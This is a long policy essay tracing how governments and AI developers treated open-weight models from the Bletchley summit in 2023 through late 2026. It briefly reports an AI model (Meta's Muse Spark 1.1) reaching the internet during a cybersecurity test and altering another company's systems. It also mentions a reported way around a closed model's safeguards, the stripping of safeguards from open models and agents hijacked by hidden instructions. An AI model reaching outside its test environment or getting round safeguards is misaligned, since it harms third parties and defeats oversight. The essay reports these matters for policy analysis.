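1. assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced
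3. explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds
4. decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold

In the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Bengio welcomed this promise but said regulation would have to accompany it.

The makers of open models still supported openness when they signed. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, promoted Llama 3, the company's latest open model, in his statement and said that wider access was essential to innovation. Najwa Aaraj, head of the Technology Innovation Institute, said the institute was committed to both safety and open-sourcing its language models.

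The commitments don't mention open models. The companies agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so a developer can still publish its weights if it judges the risk tolerable.

### Holding back a model that cannot be recalled

The Seoul commitments can still be useful after a closed model launches, but the company behind an open-weight model has to make the right decision about release before it publishes the weights. Under the commitments, developers agreed to monitor how close a model is to a risk threshold, which achieves little once the weights are public.

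The developer also has to decide which safeguards count. Under the commitments, a company may define its thresholds partly by the safeguards it has in place. It might therefore judge a model acceptable because the model refuses dangerous requests, even though the British discussion paper had already warned that people could cheaply remove such safeguards from an open model. Companies also committed to considering "foreseeable use and misuse", and removing the safeguards is foreseeable. On a strict reading, the maker of an open model should therefore test the most dangerous version that others could produce, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025, but the commitments do not make this explicit.

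A model can also become more dangerous after its release. According to the discussion paper, people can improve a finished model with better prompts, extra software tools or further training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A model just below a threshold on the day of its release could be above it a year later. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had suggested setting thresholds low to leave a margin for error. This makes particular sense for open weights, but the Seoul commitments do not require it.

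The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Taken literally, this definition excludes any open model much less capable than the best closed ones, however dangerous it is.

Each company also sets its own thresholds, though it is supposed to take advice from governments and others. On the second day in Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would be especially valuable for open models, since people in other countries can download the weights as soon as they are published.

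### Did the summits set safety against openness?

Some critics thought the largest AI companies had designed the Bletchley agenda to suit themselves. In City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*, the start-up founder Lewis Liu says the declaration reflects an agenda set by companies "seeking to dominate the policy-making process". He adds that start-ups feared those companies would stifle open-source AI. Non-profit organisations and trade unions had also criticised the guest list in an open letter to Sunak, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.

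The official documents don't support the charge that the summits opposed openness. They nearly always mention its benefits alongside its risks, and neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul commitments would stop a company from publishing a model it judged safe enough. The idea of a starker choice between safety and openness came mostly from the public quarrel around Bletchley.

Critics had more reason to worry about some of the proposals for later discussion. The chair's summary included a suggestion that governments might presume models to be dangerous until developers proved them safe. The scientists' roundtable wanted AI systems to have "non-removable off switches". Neither proposal mentions open models, but either could rule out the most capable ones. It is very hard to prove that a model will stay safe when anyone can retrain it, and someone running a copy on their own computer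 can remove the developer's off switch.

The officials had also begun with the dangers of powerful models and then asked what openness would add to them, an approach that treats openness mainly as a source of risk, even if it has some benefits. Mozilla's signatories were concerned first with the dangers of secrecy and concentrated power, for which openness is a plausible remedy. Neither the declaration nor the commitments adopted their goal of making AI more open. But France, whose digital minister had signed Mozilla's statement, was to host the next summit.

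## Paris and New Delhi, 2025–2026: openness becomes a summit goal

In the year after Bletchley, supporters of openness began to develop their own safety programme. On 19 November 2024, on the eve of a meeting of governments' AI safety institutes, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. They wanted to influence the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. According to the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the French government drew on their work for relevant parts of the summit.

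### A safety agenda for people who build with open models

The participants argued that safety depends at least as much on the system built around a model as on the model itself. A company that uses a closed model through an API usually gets some safeguards with it, such as filters that screen requests and answers. A company that downloads an open model has to find its own. In 2024 the available tools often duplicated one another and would not work together. The group therefore drew up a research agenda with five priorities:

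- ways for the communities that AI harms most to help decide what safety means
- content filters that will keep up as models change
- safety tools and infrastructure that all developers can share
- stronger safeguards for AI agents, which attackers can hijack with instructions hidden in the material the agents read
- broader lists of the harms that developers should look for

This agenda is suited to addressing unintended harms. For example, hospitals had adopted AI tools to transcribe consultations, and researchers found that some of the records contained racial remarks and imaginary treatments. A hospital wants to prevent such errors, so it will install a tool that catches them.

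The participants concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They mostly left out skilled attackers, and acknowledged that important risks remained. They thought the debate about openness had focused on malicious users and neglected careless deployment, which in their view causes many of today's most pressing problems. That is a fair complaint, but better filters do not address Seger and colleagues' case against releasing the most powerful models, which was about determined people who remove the safeguards.

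Mozilla and its partners held another workshop in Paris in December, as part of the official preparations for the summit. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* reports that participants thought the term "open source" could be too narrow for policy and sometimes sounded ideological. Some suggested the term "public interest AI", already an official summit theme, because it connected more directly with politicians' goals. Participants also wanted policymakers to reduce the dominance of a few large companies and give smaller developers access to data and computing power.

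### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1. According to Bengio and colleagues, R1 performed about as well on several tests as o1, one of OpenAI's leading closed models. By August, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

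R1 made it harder to treat the release of powerful models as a matter for a few Western companies. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so even if every signatory had kept its best weights private, people could still have downloaded a model close to the frontier. Supporters of openness could point out that users no longer had to give up much capability to control the model they used. Opponents saw R1 as shortening the preparation window, the time between a closed model reaching a dangerous capability and an open one matching it.

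Openness was already on the French agenda when DeepSeek released R1, as the organisers had chosen public interest AI as a theme. R1 made their ambitions look more practical, because a country that wanted an alternative to the big American services could now download one.

### What the Paris statement promised

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The summit's statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, gives open models a prominent place, whereas the declaration governments signed at Bletchley did not mention them. The Paris statement's first paragraph lists three principles for the summit's work: science, solutions and policy standards. The solutions were to focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

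The signatories also made it a priority to ensure AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They wanted to avoid market concentration and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. To support these goals, founding members launched a platform for public interest AI, whose work would include openness, auditing and computing power.

The signatories put "open" and "safe" in the same list, and for most models a government can pursue both without difficulty. But they did not say what should happen when a developer wants to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, which was the hard case at Bletchley. The only restriction they placed on the open models they favoured was compliance with national rules, and many countries had no rules on the subject.

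The statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or people losing control of AI.

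In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the French summit. The Paris statement was an obvious place to record whether they had done so, but it does not.

### Current AI and ROOST

Two new organisations put some of the summit's talk of openness into practice. President Emmanuel Macron launched one of them, Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. Its backers included the governments of France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, along with philanthropies and companies such as Google and Salesforce. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* describes its aims as widening access to good datasets, paying for open-source tools that make AI more transparent, and measuring AI's effects on society and the environment.

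Several experts who spoke to Computer Weekly liked the idea but worried about who would control it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expected the foundation's funders to pull it in different directions. He also said that large companies had previously used open-source communities as free labour. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that a public project might still rent its computers from a private cloud company and could be locked into a bad contract.

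The other organisation was ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that makes free, open-source safety software. It grew out of Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, according to its press release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). Its backers included Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) puts its initial funding at more than $27 million, while Camille François, who was also first author of the Columbia proceedings, gives $28 million in *Launching ROOST*.

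ROOST began with child safety, offering tools to find, review and report images of child sexual abuse. At the December workshop, researchers and start-ups had complained that they could not get data they needed to keep such material out of their systems. ROOST later worked with Mila, a Montreal research institute, on open-source AI safety, beginning with the safety of young people.

OpenAI, which then kept its leading models closed, could consistently support ROOST because publishing a safety tool carries much less risk than publishing a powerful model. An abuser might study a published detector to find ways around it, but a website that runs the detector on its own servers can update it, and users cannot remove it. The detector does not stop someone from making abusive images with an open model on a home computer, because that person has no reason to install it. People who disagree about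 open weights can therefore agree on open safety tools, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether open weights are safe.

### Who refused to sign, and who complained

The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Computer Weekly could not establish exactly why. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain joined such initiatives only when they served its national interests. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Neither speaker objected to open models in these remarks, so the refusals should not be taken as opposition to openness.

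Others shared Vance's complaints about regulation. Macron and the European Union's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, indicated that Europe would simplify its rules, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. European governments and companies committed about €200 billion to AI investment. Soon afterwards the EU dropped a proposed law that would have helped people seek redress for harm done by AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work.

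This prompted complaints that governments were pushing safety aside. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned of a race to the bottom and asked why companies so sure of their products would not hold themselves to account for making them safe. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, said countries worried about unaddressed risks would have to find other places to continue their work.

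The complaints are well founded, but enthusiasm for open models was probably not the main cause. Leaders wanted investment and lighter rules whether models were open or closed. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, one of the most committed defenders of openness, was among those worried by the attacks on regulation, and told Computer Weekly that people should be very sceptical of them.

### A weaker promise in New Delhi

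India had played a central role in Paris, and Macron confirmed that it would host the next summit. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly that the Indian government had already used open-source software to build much of the digital infrastructure that brought hundreds of millions of people into the formal economy. The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), it was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

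The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, mentions open source in one sentence. The signatories agreed that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread and adapt across industries. This is more cautious than the Paris statement, because it refers to applications without mentioning models or weights, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide how much openness it wants. The sentence appears in a passage on economic growth, and the paragraph on security does not mention openness.

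The negotiators had agreed on this wording before the summit. It already appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February that circulated among EU governments.

The declaration covers access in more detail. The signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable to all countries, and took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources and supports local innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and advice that anyone can adapt. Like ROOST, the Commons makes safety tools open but takes no position on whether models should be open.

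The declaration contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". In the paragraph on security, the signatories recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". They did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or the companies' commitments.

When the summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's later list has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain, China and Russia are all on it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and asking so little of these countries probably helped win their support.

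Supporters and critics described the change in similar terms. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India turned attention from the dangers of frontier models to economic and social development. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Andrew Ng's DeepLearning.AI welcomed a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI.

### What poorer countries wanted from open models

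India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, set out his country's position in a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, published just before the summit. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions. He called for "responsible openness" of AI models, along with fair access to computing power and data.

Most countries cannot train a leading model. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. A country that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one, keeps sensitive data in the country and does not risk losing access, which happened to foreign users of two Anthropic models four months after the summit.

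Local developers can also adapt an open model to needs that its maker overlooked. Developers in the Global South have used open-weight models to predict crop yields and interpret medical images. Language is another strong reason for local adaptation, because people speak more than 7,000 languages and AI works well in only a few. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

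This is partly a safety argument for openness. The United Nations panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also fail to recognise local crimes, such as an East African scam that uses mobile payments. A company in California may never fix these problems, but developers in Nairobi who have a model's weights can test it in their own languages and train it to respond more safely.

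Poorer countries are also more exposed to the misuse of open models because, according to the panel, they have fewer means of limiting the damage. A hospital with old computers and no security staff is an easy target wherever the attacker downloaded the model. Access alone also does not guarantee much benefit, because a country still needs data, skilled people, reliable electricity and computers to run the model. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models that are useful but not especially dangerous. These include most of the models that a clinic or a farming service needs.

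### How expert opinion moved

While the summits' organisers changed the agenda, Bengio led the scientific review that countries had agreed at Bletchley to support. Its three editions show how a large group of experts treated open weights between 2024 and 2026.

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) had no separate section on open models. It organised risks by type, such as cyberattacks, bias and job losses.

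The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, discusses openness in its summary. It says that publishing weights helps researchers find flaws but makes misuse difficult or impossible for the developer to monitor. It also reports a "high-level consensus", formed since the interim edition, that open models should be judged by their marginal risk. The report covers evidence published up to early December 2024, so this consensus predates R1.

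The 2026 edition has a section on open-weight models, in which Bengio and colleagues write that open weights are critical if most of the world is to take part in developing AI. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. But they say developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open models, and run more tests on them than on closed ones.

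The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more cautious about marginal risk than the 2025 edition. It describes marginal risk as one possible approach that is complex to apply, and warns that small increases can add up, though the 2025 edition already contained a "boiling frog" warning about the same problem. It also raises the question of who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model and causes harm, which the Paris and New Delhi texts do not address.

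The experts increasingly judged openness model by model rather than simply becoming more favourable to it, and they asked for more evidence before release as open models improved. Their position is more persuasive because the 2026 writing group included both Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had developed the marginal-risk method, and Elizabeth Seger, who had led the best-known case for caution.

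The editions are an imperfect measure of opinion because their scope also changed. The 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from the most capable models and drops the earlier chapters on market concentration and on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. Openness might ease both problems, so someone who read only the 2026 edition would see less of the case for it.

### Did openness win the argument?

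Judging only by the summit texts, governments seem to have become more favourable to open models. In 2023 they could not agree on a sentence about them in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2025, 58 states made open models a focus of their work, and a year later even the United States and Britain endorsed a text with favourable language on open source. Mozilla's signatories had asked for more scrutiny, more competition and wider access, and the Paris statement includes some of each.

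But supporters of openness did not win the safety argument at either summit. Governments did not accept in either text that publishing powerful models makes people safer, or even that the dangers are small. The signatories in Paris endorsed openness mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits and limit the power of large companies, and those in New Delhi mainly as a way to help businesses and public services use AI. Someone who opposed releasing the weights of the most dangerous models could have signed both texts without changing their mind.

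At Bletchley, governments focused on which models might be too dangerous, and open release looked like a source of risk. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, their focus had shifted to who would get to use and control AI, which made open release look like part of the answer. The evidence on misuse had still not settled which models were too dangerous. If anything, R1 made that question more urgent, because open models were now closer to the frontier.

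Supporters of openness can reply that changing the subject was an achievement. They had argued since 2023 that governments paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to concentrated power. At the December workshop, some of them had proposed "public interest AI" as a better way to make their case. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a real danger for a country with no AI company. Governments were right to discuss it, but could have done so without dropping the earlier question.

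The change had a practical drawback, because neither text sets out what a developer should do before publishing a powerful model or what a government should do if the developer gets it wrong. Z.ai therefore had no guidance from the two latest summits when it had to decide how to release GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### The United Nations panel

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025, considered the benefits and dangers of openness together. Its co-chairs came from different sides of the dispute around Bletchley. Bengio had called for controls on the most capable models, while the journalist Maria Ressa had signed Mozilla's statement.

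In its preliminary report, the United Nations panel calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology and says it makes outside audits possible. As an example, the panel says researchers can train a small program to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can try this on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access.

The panel also compares four ways of developing and releasing a model:

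| Type of model | Control that others gain | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | None | As high as possible, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Openly developed from the start (rare) | As high as possible | Almost none |

The panel judges that publishing data and code as well as weights gives others more control but reduces the developer's power to limit misuse only a little further. If so, a company that has already decided to release its weights has only a weak safety reason to withhold its data and code. The top row should concern closed developers too, because even they cannot yet prevent enough misuse.

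The panel concludes that there is a safety gap between open and closed models, and that eliminating it will matter more as open models become able to threaten national infrastructure. It notes that researchers consistently call for rigorous tests before publication, and suggests that the United Nations could help coordinate testing standards. It does not say how strict the standards should be, because its mandate is to describe the evidence without prescribing policy.

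The panel calls the AI summits and similar meetings useful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and proposes a permanent forum at the United Nations as one way to continue the discussion. The United Nations scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, days after the preliminary report appeared. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

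## How governments and developers changed course, 2023–2026

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. The order also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, but it did not restrict open weights.

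### Washington decides to wait and watch

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department. In July 2024 it advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict those then available (NTIA 2024, fact sheet). NTIA's *Recommendations* explain that there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made it harder to collect more evidence.

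NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance how they might respond. Closed models could provide an early warning, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Because a release is permanent, restrictions work best if they come before open models catch up.

That plan is sensible but demanding, because officials would have perhaps a few months to notice the danger in a closed model, agree that it was serious, and stop other companies from publishing anything similar. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also thought restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

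Officials would also have trouble deciding which models to watch. Biden's order had defined powerful models partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. By the time NTIA reported, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, was beating the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B on several tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

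President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek published R1 the same day.

### California tries to make developers responsible

While NTIA was writing its report, California's legislature was considering a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely.

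The first version of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models. No developer can shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so many saw the bill as a ban on large open models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it so that the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. Another of his amendments made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result.

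The amendments dealt with the most obvious objection but left a harder one. Someone can strip a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to show it had taken reasonable care to prevent the resulting harm. Both sides were probably right about the most capable models. Supporters could say this was the bill's purpose, since a developer can foresee that people will remove safeguards. Opponents could say no company would publish a large model if it might be sued over what strangers did to it.

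Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it. Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed it, so it is hard to present the bill as a plot by closed developers against open ones. Anthropic wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to both open and closed models and does not require a shutdown mechanism.

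### Europe exempts most open models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives open models an exemption with an upper limit. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and businesses that build on the model. A developer can skip this if it publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

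The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

The threshold is simple to apply but a rough guide to danger. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

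- *Llama 3.1 405B*: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations
- *DeepSeek V3*, the model underneath R1: 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's model is well above the threshold, while DeepSeek's R1 is at about a third of it, although R1 was better at difficult reasoning. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model and justify the designation. As developers learn to train more efficiently, more of the strongest open models may fall outside the automatic rule.

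### The Trump administration sides with open models

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own strategy, which is reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House now wanted to encourage open-weight models, partly for reasons that supporters of openness had long given, such as the needs of start-ups, researchers and organisations with confidential data. It also argued that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", so America needed leading ones "founded on American values". This argument had been much less prominent in 2023.

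The Trump AI plan's support for open models was unexpected, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers. To help them, the administration wanted to make computing power easier to rent, partly through financial markets like those for other commodities. The administration also asked NTIA to help persuade small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. A year earlier, NTIA had recommended monitoring these models for danger.

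In the same plan, the administration also addressed dangerous abilities by calling for research on controlling AI and for government tests of national security risks. But it asked officials to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. These faults matter to ordinary users but have little to do with whether a criminal can misuse the model.

### One closed model disappears

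On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, intelligence and security agencies would use classified tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to qualify. Companies would give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

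Ten days later the administration issued a mandatory order instead. The export-control directive required Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

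According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process. It argued that if one narrow weakness were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything.

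Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. But if the company's description is accurate, the order applied a stricter standard to a monitored, closed model than anyone applied to unmonitored open models.

The next day, 13 June, Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June, under a licence with almost no conditions. The download is 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), so few people could run the model at home, but any company with enough servers could.

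The timing made the American order look more futile than it was. GLM-5.2 was not known to match Fable 5 at hacking. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* compares it with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 204 days earlier. So the order could still have kept the most advanced abilities away from some foreigners. For everyday programming, though, customers who had lost Fable 5 now had a good substitute that no government could switch off. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called the loss of America's flagship model at that moment "a severe economic dagger".

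Lambert also saw that if the US government thought Fable 5 too dangerous to leave on the market, it might one day decide the same about a Chinese open model. Officials could make American websites and cloud companies remove the model, but they could not withdraw every copy as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Anthropic's withdrawal was temporary, and by early August Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had published a game he built with Fable 5.

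### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, one independent index ranked it third in the world and another ranked it second. Moonshot said the model still trailed the best closed models.

On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to deal with them.

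Within days, two senior officials had made the threat public. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table". Both men were accusing the company of theft, not of releasing a dangerous model. Whether a model was copied does not determine how useful it would be to a hacker.

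People also disagreed about how much Moonshot owed to distillation. Uren reports that Lambert considered its importance overstated, and that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted it could explain K3's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI had reason to say the opposite.

Nvidia and its allies published their letter on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

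Besides open weights, the signatories defended distillation, calling it a widely used technique. They asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts. Amodei, who published his reply on the day Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, wanted governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the signatories also consider improper extraction from closed models a legitimate concern. They differ over when acceptable distillation becomes improper extraction, and neither offers a precise test.

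A third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In it, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had just signed the letter against restrictions on open weights. The two positions are compatible, but an agreement to slow down would be difficult to enforce if capable models were already on computers worldwide.

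Four months later, officials had still not restricted or penalised Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November. The letter may have helped, though it was not the only reason to wait. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences at Anthropic, which the company said had cut by 90–99% the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models. Trump's adviser David Sacks suggested that such measures made government action less urgent.

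### A review that skips open weights

The voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June took shape in August, but the government did not publish its guidelines. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says they reportedly exempted open-weight models from American companies. MacCarthy thought the exemption seemed to cover Chinese models too. He attributed it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, and he thought the lobbying had gone too far. It had aimed to prevent a ban on open models but also helped exempt them from review.

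His example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be strange to examine version 1.1 because Meta can still control it, yet leave out version 1.2 because Meta will lose control of it once the weights are published.

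Some people defend the exemption by arguing that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testing those safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but developers of closed models can watch for this and respond, so the comparison is weaker than he suggests. A better answer is that reviewers can test what an open model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

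MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews compulsory and ban models that fail. He accepts that some people would still get hold of banned weights, but points out that most people rely on sites such as Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses and probably from many careless or unskilled wrongdoers. It would do much less to stop a competent criminal who had a copy, and almost nothing to stop a foreign government.

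The practical question is how many attackers fall into the first group. Nobody has measured that.

### Congress turns to purchasing

The measures members of Congress proposed in autumn 2026 mostly concerned who could buy Chinese models. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. According to Zhou, the bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies would also have to avoid software that relied on those models.

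The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contained a similar rule for the Defense Department. Section 1651 named Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It also covered "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a banned model through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

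Without the derivative rule, a company could fine-tune Qwen slightly and sell it under a new name. But the rule could also cover models that have changed a great deal. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, its news agency, that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own systems. Under section 1651, officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

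Supporters of such limits argue that keeping data in the United States does not remove the danger. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, said that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves. He and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had opened an investigation into companies that use Chinese AI. They wrote to three:

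- *Airbnb*, which uses Qwen in customer service but said that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models
- *Anysphere*, which built the Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi
- *DoorDash*, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi

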